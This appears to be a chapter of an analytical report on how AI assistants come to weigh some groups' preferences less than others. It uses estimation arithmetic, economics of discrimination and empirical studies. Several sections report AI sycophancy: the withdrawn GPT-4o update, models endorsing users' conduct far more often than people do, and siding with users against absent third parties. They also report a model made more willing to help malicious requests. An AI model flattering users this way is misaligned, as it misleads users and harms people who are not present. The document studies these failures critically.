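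The workers had marked the words that led to their decisions, and in 73% of the pairs who labeled such a post differently, the marked words overlapped substantially. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain most of these splits. The workers seem to have focused on the same words but used different thresholds for applying a label.

The researchers then trained a language model on the majority labels. It matched them on 80% of undisputed posts but only 58% of disputed ones. When it was wrong about a post on the line between hate speech and offensive language, its average confidence was still 71%. Training on the proportions of the workers' labels instead did not significantly change accuracy. A third model learned each worker's labels separately and averaged its predictions. It was less confident when wrong, at 50%, but it matched the majority label on only 55% of disputed posts.

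Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers should change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graded scale of harm. The confidence figures support their concern, because a user of the first model would have little warning that people disagreed. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers scored all three models against the majority label and so counted the minority's answer as wrong. In a two-to-one split, workers match the majority only two times in three, so 58% is not far below a typical worker's score. The study also covers only one dataset and tests no reward models.

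HateXplain includes no information about the workers' backgrounds, so the title's claim about minority values remains untested. The outvoted workers might belong to one community or be different people each time. An auditor with a log that includes backgrounds can find out by calculating how often each group's members are outvoted. If nine raters in ten come from group A and the rest from group B, three raters judge each pair, and the groups always disagree, a rater from B is outvoted 81% of the time and a rater from A 1%.

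## Checking how uneven knowledge of people changes decisions

Developers can estimate each group's preference separately and weight the two estimates equally, instead of pooling comparisons. But the estimate for B still rests on less evidence, and a system that sensibly accounts for this will tend to follow A's preference when the groups disagree.

### Estimating a preference from a few readings

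Suppose an assistant needs a default for questions about ageing parents, and the proposed action is to give the choice answer. This action has an average value to the members of each group, on a scale that means the same for everyone. The system can't observe that value and has only readings, such as individual members' ratings, each equal to the group's true value plus an error.

The system also starts with a prior guess. Suppose the true values of different actions spread around this guess with a variance of 1, and the errors in single readings have a variance of 10. One reading is then weak evidence. Averaging n readings reduces the error variance to 10/n, because independent errors partly cancel out.

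If values and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which is n/10 for the average reading and 1 for the prior guess. The average reading therefore gets a share of

(n/10) / (n/10 + 1) = n / (n + 10),

and the prior guess gets the rest:

estimate = [n / (n + 10)] × average reading + [10 / (n + 10)] × prior guess.

The average of ten readings gets half the weight, and the average of 90 gets nine-tenths. This discount makes estimates more accurate overall. With ten readings, it reduces the mean squared error from 1 for the plain average to 0.5. Developers rarely program this formula into a language model, but some common training methods have a similar effect. In simple statistical models, for example, the usual penalty on large coefficients is equivalent to a prior guess that they are zero.

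### A decision that goes the wrong way

Suppose the action is worth +1 to group A and −1.5 to group B. The groups are the same size, so a system that weighs everyone equally should refuse it. The system has 90 readings of A and 10 of B, and both averages happen to equal the true values.

| What the system uses | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Refuse |
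| Estimates, with a prior guess of 0 for both | +0.9 | −0.75 | +0.15 | Take |
| Estimates, with A's estimate as the prior guess for B | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 | Take |

The system adds the two estimates with equal weight and still takes an action it should refuse. In the last row, half of B's estimate comes from A.

If each estimate were the average of the group's readings, equal weights on the estimates would give the groups equal influence. With the discount and a prior guess of 0, raising A's true value by 1 raises the sum by 0.9 on average, and raising B's by 1 raises it by 0.5. A therefore has 64% of the influence, less than the 90% it would have from pooling but more than its 50% share of the population. If A's estimate is also used as the prior guess for B, A's share of the influence rises to 73%.

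With a prior guess of 0, more than 15 readings of B would reverse the decision, because B's estimate would then fall below −0.9. If the prior guess for B is A's estimate, it would take more than 30. Learning more about A alone makes the decision harder to reverse. With unlimited readings of A, its estimate would be +1, and with a prior guess of 0 for B, it would take more than 20 readings of B to stop the action, up from 15.

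Sample averages vary by chance, so the system would not always make this mistake. With these true values and a prior guess of 0, it would wrongly take the action about 60% of the time, compared with about 21% if it had 50 readings of each group.

### What the less familiar group loses

The example fixes B's true value at −1.5, so it shows only a case where the estimate falls short. With a correct prior, the estimates are right on average. Among all the actions that the system estimates at −0.75 for B, some are really worth −1.5 and others about 0, but their average is −0.75. No other use of the same readings would give a higher expected total.

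Among actions actually worth −1.5 to B, the average estimate is −0.75. The system mistakes B's strong objections and wishes for mild ones. It makes the same mistake with A, but to a much smaller degree.

We can measure what B loses over a long hypothetical series of proposed actions whose values to A and B are independent, average 0 and have a variance of 1, as the prior assumes. The system takes every action whose estimated total value to A and B is positive. The table shows the average gain per proposal, counting refused actions as 0.

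| Readings of A and B | Estimates | Gain to A | Gain to B | Total | Disagreements that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | Discounted | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 64% |
| 90 and 10 | Plain averages | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 50 and 50 | Discounted | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 50% |
| Unlimited | Either | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 50% |

B gains about 40% less than it would if the system had perfect information about everyone, while A gains slightly more because the system often fails to detect B's objections. Using plain averages gives the groups equal influence and lowers the total gain by only about 4%, so a designer who cares about equal influence could reasonably accept that loss. But plain averages reduce A's gain a good deal and help B less than an even split of the readings would.

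All this assumes that the prior is correct. If it is wrong, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose that on questions of family duty, the true values for B centre on −1 and the prior guess is 0. With ten readings, the estimates for B are too high by 0.5 on average, and this bias always favours A if A's values lean the other way. Using A's estimate as the prior guess for B is reasonable on questions where the two groups usually agree, but it biases the estimates for B on questions where they are known to differ.

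An auditor can test the prior by collecting actions that the system estimates at about −0.75 for B and asking enough of B's members to measure the actions' true value to B. If the average is near −0.75, the prior is about right for such actions. If it is −1.2, the system regularly underestimates B's objections.

### When asking is worth the cost

Another reading is valuable only if it might change a decision. In the example, the estimated sum is +0.15, close to zero, and most of the uncertainty concerns B. Ten more readings of B would raise the expected total for this one decision by about 0.10, compared with about 0.002 for ten more of A. If the estimated sum were +1, even the ten readings of B would add only 0.001, because they would hardly ever reverse the decision.

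These figures are for a single decision, but a default answer may apply in thousands of conversations. The developer should multiply the value of asking by the number of times the decision will apply, then compare the result with the cost of the readings.

Spreading readings evenly also saves money. In the series of proposals, 24 readings of each group would produce the same total gain as 90 of A and 10 of B, with fewer than half as many readings. But B may be harder to reach. If a reading of B costs four times as much as one of A, a budget that would buy 100 readings of A is best spent on 40 of A and 15 of B. An impartial developer would then still know A better. Choosing to know B equally well would favour equal treatment but somewhat reduce the total gain.

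The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, so ten ratings by one enthusiast are worth much less than ten by different people.

### The same arithmetic in hiring

Economists have used this calculation to study how employers treat groups of workers. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, modelled employers who can't observe skill directly and rely on test scores and group membership. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best prediction as

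predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score,

where γ, the test's reliability, is the variance of skill divided by the variance of the scores. If skill has a variance of 1 and the test's error has a variance of 10/n, γ is n/(n + 10), the same discount as before.

Economists call this statistical discrimination, in contrast to taste-based discrimination, in which an employer simply prefers not to hire members of a group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) reports that much research has tested one or both theories in labour, housing and credit markets. For an AI system, the parallel distinction is between predicting a group's preferences badly and giving those preferences too little weight.

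Aigner and Cain argue that Phelps's model does not produce discrimination against a group as a whole. If two groups have the same average skill, employers predict the same average skill for both and pay them the same on average. High scorers in the group with the less reliable test earn less than those in the other group, but low scorers earn more.

That balance disappears when employers hire only people above a cut-off. The less familiar group then loses if selection is strict and gains if it is lenient. In an extreme case that Aigner and Cain describe, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and employers hire only those they expect to be above average. They hire half the white workers and none of the Black workers, although the two groups are equally skilled. With the milder discounts from the example, employers would hire 14.6% of A and 7.9% of B if the cut-off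 were one unit above average, and 85% of A and 92% of B if it were one unit below.

Choosing whether to take an action is more like hiring than like setting pay, because the system either takes the action or doesn't. Overestimating B's gain from an action it refuses therefore can't offset overlooking an objection to another action. Chambers and Echenique (2018) describe a related argument about hiring, in which workers from the group with more informative signals may be more valuable to a firm even before it sees any individual's signal.

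Employers may also dislike uncertainty itself. Aigner and Cain subtract a penalty from predicted skill that grows with the remaining uncertainty, so the group with the less reliable test earns less on average. In an AI system, such caution could hurt B when B stands to gain from an action and protect B when it stands to lose. Suppose the system subtracts half the remaining variance from each estimate, which is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. If it had to choose between helping A and helping B, and estimated both gains at 0.5, it would help A. But in the example with the choice answer, the sum would fall from +0.15 to −0.15, and the system would correctly refuse.

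Aigner and Cain conclude that statistical theories probably don't explain most discrimination in labour markets. They expect competition to drive out employers who are wrong about a group's average skill, and they expect firms to develop better tests if poor ones are costly. Both pressures are likely to be weaker on an AI developer. If few people in B are paying customers, a chatbot that misjudges B may lose few customers. It may lose none if the people it misjudges are not its users, like the mother in the question about the care home.

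### Assistance games with several people

In an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff, which it must infer from what she does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people who want different things. The people act first, and the machine then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

The researchers prove that learning everyone's favourite option is not enough. Suppose one member of A and one member of B value three answers as follows.

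| Answer | Value to the member of A | Value to the member of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice answer | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Balanced answer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Duty answer | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

If each person always picks a favourite, the machine's data never shows anyone picking the balanced answer, which is best for the two together. A million more observations of the same kind would not help. If the machine served only one person, knowing that person's favourite would be enough. An auditor should therefore check what the readings of B measure as well as how many there are.

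In one method that Fickinger and colleagues propose, the machine carries out a person's choice only if she has not made it before. This gives her a reason to choose her second favourite next, and the machine gradually learns her whole ranking. Learning has a drawback here too, because while one person is in control, the machine acts on her wishes and not the group's.

People may also misrepresent what they want. The follow-up paper *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that copy the average features of everyone's demonstrations. Suppose A's demonstrations mention duty in 20% of answers, and B wants the machine to mention it in 50%. If B demonstrates 50%, the machine will mention duty in only 35% of its answers, but B can raise that to 50% by demonstrating 80%. In a small simulated world, the researchers' program quickly found exaggerations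 of this kind.

The discount on scarce readings gives B a similar reason to exaggerate. In the example with the choice answer, B could stop the action by making its ratings average below −1.8, when honest ratings would average −1.5. A system that expected exaggeration might then discount B's ratings further, which would hurt the honest members.

Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters trained it to make racist remarks by sending messages that were both extreme and numerous. To counter the extreme messages, the researchers propose learning from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. In a vote with three people and three options, voters with a third of all possible preferences could gain by misrepresenting them. That share would fall to a ninth if each voter also received the option she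 voted for and cared about it as much as the group's result. People who demonstrate more often have more at stake in their demonstrations, so they have less reason to mislead. By the same reasoning, a group that the system rarely consults has the most reason to exaggerate.

Both papers rely on proofs and toy simulations. They show which problems a well-meaning system can face, but not how often those problems occur in deployed assistants.

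### How well models predict people in 59 countries

There is better evidence on whether language models represent some populations more accurately than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models from the Llama, Mistral, GLM and Qwen families on 160 World Values Survey questions that were asked in all 59 countries between 2017 and 2022. Each prompt gave a country and two other traits, such as gender and age, and instructed the model to answer as a person with those traits would. The prompts covered 2,420 such combinations, each matching more than ten real respondents.

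The researchers compared the probability each model gave to each possible answer with the share of real people who chose it. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical. Average scores ranged from 0.54 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.74 for GLM-4-9B. Each model scored 0.10 to 0.14 higher on its best-predicted country than on its worst. This gap was widest for GLM-4-9B and narrowest for ChatGLM3-6B, an older related model.

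Models predicted people in Australia, North America and Europe best, and did worse in countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per capita, a larger share of people who use the internet, better government and a more individualistic culture. These conditions tend to occur together, so the correlations can't show which matters. The study also didn't measure the models' training text, so it can't confirm that a shortage of text is the cause.

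Jian and colleagues looked more closely at Iraq, where more than 95% of people surveyed said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both countries. On more than half of all questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' answers.

This looks like a system that has little data on Iraqis and falls back on a guess based on Americans. The family question alone doesn't prove this, since the model was also wrong about Americans and may have made a noncommittal guess for everyone. A question about freedom and security is stronger evidence. When forced to choose, 90% of Jordanians preferred security and 70% of Americans preferred freedom. With an English prompt, the largest Qwen model gave a 100% probability that Jordanians would choose freedom, whereas a noncommittal guess would have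 been closer to 50%.

### What made the predictions more accurate or more even

With an Arabic prompt, the same model gave a probability of 79% that Jordanians would choose security. The researchers tried prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish on eight models. These usually improved accuracy for countries where people speak those languages, but the Llama 3 models did worse in Arabic and the smallest Qwen model did worse in Spanish. In four models, the accuracy gaps between countries narrowed or stayed about the same. In the other four, accuracy rose much more for one language group than for the rest, and that group became the one the model predicted best.

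Adding local information worked better. For each question, the researchers told the model how the same type of person had answered three other survey questions. The table shows the results when the researchers chose those three based on the words they shared with the question being asked.

| Model | Accuracy without local answers | Accuracy with them | Gap between countries without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
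| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.768 | 0.140 | 0.082 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.096 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.711 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.108 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.122 | 0.110 |

The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted countries. Llama-2-7B's predictions became more even across countries but less accurate, which doesn't help the people it now predicts worse. How the researchers chose the extra questions also mattered. When they had a mid-sized Qwen model expand on each question in its own words before searching, its gap grew from 0.102 to 0.149. The model's own assumptions may have led the search to answers that confirmed them. This remedy gives the system more data about B, so it depends on someone having already surveyed B.

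Further training on text in a local language helped less. The researchers tested versions of Llama 2 with extra training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but by only about 1.6% for Arabic speakers, with results ranging from a 3.4% rise in Morocco to a 1.2% fall in Jordan. A model may learn little about any one country from text in a language that many countries share.

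Preference tuning mostly failed to improve accuracy or narrow the gaps. Five models were tuned on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, labeled by either people or a GPT model. Tuning on human labels usually preserved accuracy better, but did not reliably make it more even. This is unsurprising because the original American raters were not trying to predict other people's answers.

A second international survey, covering 20 countries, gave similar results for the gaps, local information and preference tuning. More than half of those countries are in Europe, so the survey is a weaker test of the regional pattern. The findings are also limited to multiple-choice answers and national populations, and they may miss minorities within a country.

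All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may predict more accurately. Size alone did not solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was no more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version. The largest Qwen model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen models, but its results were the most uneven of all nine models, relative to its average.

### Separating poor knowledge from low weight

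The study measured how familiar a model was with each group, not how much influence each group had on its decisions. A model could misjudge what Iraqis want and still give their interests full weight. Poor prediction can even favour the less familiar group, B, since a model that exaggerated B's objections would give them too much weight. But errors that pull estimates of B's preferences towards A's, as in the Iraqi and Jordanian cases, make B easier to overlook when the two groups disagree.

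An auditor can look for such errors by choosing about 50 actions on which A and B differ and surveying enough people to know the true values well. She then asks the system to estimate each action's value to each group, and plots the estimates against the true values. Slopes of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B would match the discounts in the example. She can also work out the prior guess from the line. If the slope for B is 0.5, and the system estimates +0.45 for an action worth 0 to B, the prior guess must be 0.45 / 0.5 = +0.9, which would suggest that the system is using A's preference as its guess for B's.

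Next, she should have the system decide on each action twice, first with its own estimates and then with the surveyed values in the prompt. If a decision changes in B's favour the second time, that suggests the system knew too little about B, and more readings should help. If the system still chooses actions that harm B more than they benefit A, better information hasn't solved the problem, and she should test directly whether it gives B's interests less weight.

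## Checking what interaction history adds

The 90 readings of A and 10 of B were a fixed set, but a deployed assistant gathers more data with every conversation. This interaction history changes the assistant for everyone if developers train the next version on it, but only for one user if the product saves it as notes and adds them to that user's later prompts.

An auditor can measure the effect of memory by asking one version of the assistant the same questions with and without a user's notes. The effect of training is harder to isolate. She can compare successive versions on a new account with no notes, but developers usually change other things between versions.

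### Whose conversations become training data

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. Use varies a good deal by age and country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults who had given their age, and that use was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report found that Singapore's share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of working-age people, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times.

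On the question about the mother, then, people young enough to be her grandchildren probably supply far more conversations than people her own age.

Developers don't train on every conversation. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Users can often opt out, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees. The training data may therefore include a student's daily chats on a free account but none of a lawyer's chats on her firm's paid account.

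An auditor can estimate a group's share of the training data by multiplying its number of users by their average number of conversations and by the fraction the developer may use, then dividing by the total for all groups. Suppose groups A and B have 500 users each. A's users hold 12 conversations a week and B's hold 4, so A supplies 75% of all conversations. If the developer may use 60% of A's conversations and 90% of B's, A's share of the training data falls to 67%. Its share of ratings may be different again, because few users press the rating buttons.

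### How poor service removes people from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people whom a system serves badly stop using it. Their model comes down to

next round's users = current users × share who stay + new users,

calculated separately for each group. Developers retrain the system each round to minimise the average error over whoever is left. A smaller group counts for less in that average, so the system serves it worse, and more of its members leave.

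Suppose an assistant starts with 600 users from group A and 400 from group B, and every user supplies the same amount of data. Also suppose that the assistant learns the larger group's wishes better, so the share of each group that stays is 25% plus that group's share of users. In every round, another 125 people join from each group.

| | Users from A | Users from B | A's share | A who will stay | B who will stay |
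|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| After round 1 | 635 | 385 | 62% | 87% | 63% |
| After round 2 | 679 | 367 | 65% | 90% | 60% |
| After round 3 | 736 | 345 | 68% | 93% | 57% |

The developer's overall figures look better each time. Service to B has become worse, but the share of all users who stay rises from 77% to 82% because the people most likely to leave have already left.

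Whether the gap grows depends on how strongly the quality of the service affects people's decisions to leave. If the share of a group who stay were 60% plus only three-tenths of that group's share of users, new arrivals would gradually restore the balance, and A's share would fall from 60% to 57% after three rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues support their argument with proofs, simulations and a test of a text-autocomplete system, so their results don't show how strong the loop is in a chatbot.

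An auditor can follow each group's users over several updates and ask those who leave why. The audit should also check individual topics, because someone from group B may keep using an assistant for spreadsheets but stop asking it about her family after two irritating answers. She would still be counted as an active user, but the next round of family conversations would contain less from B.

### When users' ratings reward agreement

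Users who stay can also teach an assistant behaviour they would not want on reflection. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered and agreed with people too much, which researchers call sycophancy.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update.

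This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But independent evidence from users' votes supports it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far the answers in three sets of comparisons agreed with the user. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the share of Chatbot Arena votes that favored the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share that favored the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points lower, so raters there slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

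The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't isolate the difference between users and hired raters. It may also reflect the raters' instructions. Someone voting in the Arena is often judging an answer to her own question, and has an interest in hearing that she was right. The gap in the Arena was smaller across all kinds of claims, at 8.6 points, and many of the agreeable answers agreed with something true.

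When users pick the better of two answers, developers may also discard some of the choices as careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models and using each person's record to estimate how attentive she is. Their formula is

chance of picking the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often an attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always takes care.

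Much of Cai and Li's analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose it is 0.7 for most users, but members of B pick the "stronger" model only 52% of the time because they dislike how it talks about families. The formula gives them an attentiveness of 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, and a filter would remove most of them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts where preferences differ. A developer who skips that step would reduce B's influence while believing it had only improved data quality.

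### Does remembering a user improve the service?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for relationship advice, and 992 of them completed the study. Participants talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

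Participants noticed the personalisation, but neither personalised group found the chatbot significantly more useful or competent than the control group did, or felt significantly closer to it. After the first session, both were less inclined than the control group to follow its advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had no stored history at that point, so its instructions to personalise are a more likely cause than the memory. The gap later narrowed for the group with survey profiles.

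People using the chatbot with memory revealed more about themselves as the week went on, with disclosures increasing by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the control group. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that memory could widen the difference in familiarity between regular and occasional users even when it doesn't make the product more useful. The results don't include how often the chatbot agreed with people, so they can't show whether memory made it more sycophantic.

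Personal tuning did slightly better. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited people back two years after they had rated answers for PRISM, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model, and the second was the same model tuned on the pooled PRISM ratings. The third also learned a profile of each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth was a generic model with the participant's details in the prompt, which is closer to how deployed products usually personalise.

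| Model | First answer chosen | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on pooled ratings, with a learned personal profile | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic, with personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

On a 100-point rating scale, tuning on everyone's ratings added 4.3 points, and learning about the individual added about 1.5 more. Putting personal details in the prompt made the answers less popular, mostly because it made them shorter. People about whom a system has little information may therefore lose little by using the model tuned on pooled ratings. But the 1.5 points are an average over participants, and someone with unusual values might gain much more.

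Some of the tuned models' apparent improvement may have come from sycophancy. A language model scored the answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the two tuned models averaged half a point higher than the other two. With length and the other measured traits held fixed, each extra point of sycophancy came with a rating 2.25 points higher, so sycophancy may account for about 1.1 points of the gain in ratings. More specific answers may have contributed about twice as much, so the tuned models probably did become more helpful too. These figures are correlations and give only a rough idea of how much each trait contributed.

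### Does it also increase agreement?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

A stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though giving Llama the user's actual conversations increased its agreement by 25%. Some of the increase didn't depend on information about the user, since invented conversations also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama and 9% for Gemini.

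Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics. Students' ratings showed that the explanations moved towards their views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the views of 71% of the students fairly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. If an assistant can guess one user's politics from a few conversations but misreads another's, its explanations will follow the first user's views more closely. With only 38 students, the study couldn't test whether that happens to particular groups.

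Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test with invented users. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which a user made a doubtful claim, and counted how often the models failed to challenge the claim when they should have. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models must have been responding to the match between the profile and the message. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no profile.

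The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The small effect for Claude Opus 4.6, together with Jain and colleagues' result for GPT-5.1, suggests that a developer can offer memory without making the model agree with users much more. Neither experiment measures how often the problem occurs in deployed products, where notes may be incomplete or wrong.

How users expressed themselves mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models wrongly went along with 34% of messages from users who signalled they didn't want disagreement, and with 14% from users who invited it. If members of A tend to assert their views and members of B tend to ask whether they are wrong, the assistant will defer to A more often, even if it has equally good information about both groups.

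The evidence so far suggests that giving a model information about a user increases its agreement with that user more reliably than it makes its answers more helpful, although some models resist the effect. None of the experiments discussed here measured both agreement and helpfulness for the same people using stored notes. An auditor could measure both by asking users to compare an answer written with their notes to one written without them, while independent readers check each answer for mistakes and unwarranted agreement.

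### Taking the user's side against someone absent

When a question involves two people, an AI that agrees with the user can also harm the other person. For example, a daughter may describe her mother's demands from her own point of view, and the mother isn't there to correct the account.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. On 3,027 general questions, the people endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time. The researchers reported that the models' rate was 47% higher, which became 49% higher in the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Both figures are easy to misread as relative increases. The Decoder reads the chart in percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above the human figure. On that reading,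 the models endorsed the user's conduct 77 to 94% of the time, about twice as often as people did.

The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in every post. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test on posts from the same forum, the average was 42%, with a range from 18% to 65%.

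Reddit's voters had also read only the writer's account, so hearing one side can't explain the whole gap. But the set contains no posts where voters had cleared the writer, so any judge who sometimes disagrees with the voters would look lenient. The human answers came largely from Reddit and advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues note that these answers probably reflect American norms. A model might reasonably judge a family dispute differently for a user in Lagos.

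*FIGS* (2026) criticises some of *ELEPHANT*'s other scores for counting warmth as sycophancy. An assistant can tell the daughter that she sounds exhausted without telling her that she is right, and a curt answer can still be unfair to her mother. So an auditor should score the verdict separately from the tone.

A better test is to give the model the same conflict from each side in turn, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes. Suppose an auditor does this with 100 disputes between daughters and mothers. If the assistant sides with the daughter in 70 when the daughter asks, and with the mother in 70 when the mother asks, then in at least 40 disputes it must have told both that they were right, which no consistent moral view can produce.

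The two accounts may contain different facts, however. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) deals with this by rewriting a first-person post so that it describes "Person A" and "Person B", keeping every material fact unchanged, and comparing where the blame falls. A softer verdict for "I" than for "Person A" would then come from how the story was told. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), responses to conflicts between teachers and students sided with the narrator in 4 of 9 first-person tellings and in none of 9 third-person ones. That was the largest of several contrasts and could easily be chance, so it is a reason to test more cases.

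Cheng and colleagues also measured how the advice affects the person who gets it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the answers 9% higher and trusted the chatbot more.

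The affirming chatbot was compared with the non-affirming one, not with getting no advice, so the difference may come partly from the non-affirming chatbot talking people out of their position. Either way, the ratings would favor the chatbot that left the other person worse off. If a developer trained on those ratings, the absent mother would lose influence to her daughter, who may never have meant to take it.

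### What a model has read about its users

How far a model favours its user can also depend on text about users in general. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the Qwen3-32B model on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads. The sets described people using AI for the same tasks but gave them different motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit others in another.

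The model that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It helped less than the original model with harmless requests (scoring 0.79 against 0.87) but more with malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). In a game where it could send money to a partner who might return some, it sent an average of $7.30 to a person with a record of repaying generously, but $3.70 to an AI user with the same record.

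The same training nearly removed the model's preference for tasks that helped its user over tasks that helped a third party, cutting it from 1.57 to 0.15 on the researchers' scale. This effect was less clear in a second model, OLMo. The first model had also become suspicious and more willing to assist wrongdoing, so its weaker preference was hardly an improvement in fairness. An auditor who finds that an assistant no longer favors its user should therefore check whether it now treats everyone worse.

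Even when such text made up only 1% of the training material, the model endorsed the exploitative description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text. The study varied the training text about AI users as a whole. It remains untested whether reports of misuse from one country would make an assistant distrust users from that country.

### How much favour is too much

One reply is that serving the user is the assistant's job. A daughter who wants help writing to her brother about the cost of a care home is entitled to a persuasive letter, and her brother can ask his own assistant to help him answer it. As the earlier discussion of yardsticks allowed, giving the user some extra weight can be fair if everyone gets the same amount.

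This defence is strongest when each side has an advocate. The figures on age and country suggest that many people affected by an assistant's advice have no advocate, and an 85-year-old mother may well be one of them. The defence also justifies advocacy better than it justifies advice. When the daughter asks whether she is being unfair, an assistant that automatically says no has failed to do what she asked.

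Telling the assistant to consider the user's deeper interests creates another problem, because the assistant may favor its own opinions. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had models vote on public policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The models either predicted how each person would vote, as "delegates", or estimated what would be best for that person, as "trustees". On contested questions, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default opinion for 57% of the people when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee focused on the long term. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. The votes cast for Republicans and people on low incomes changed most.

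Trustees moved closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccines and carbon emissions, where a user may well want to be corrected. But there are no such experts on what a daughter owes her mother. An assistant that overrode the daughter's view for her own good could simply be replacing it with the values of the people who supplied most of its data.

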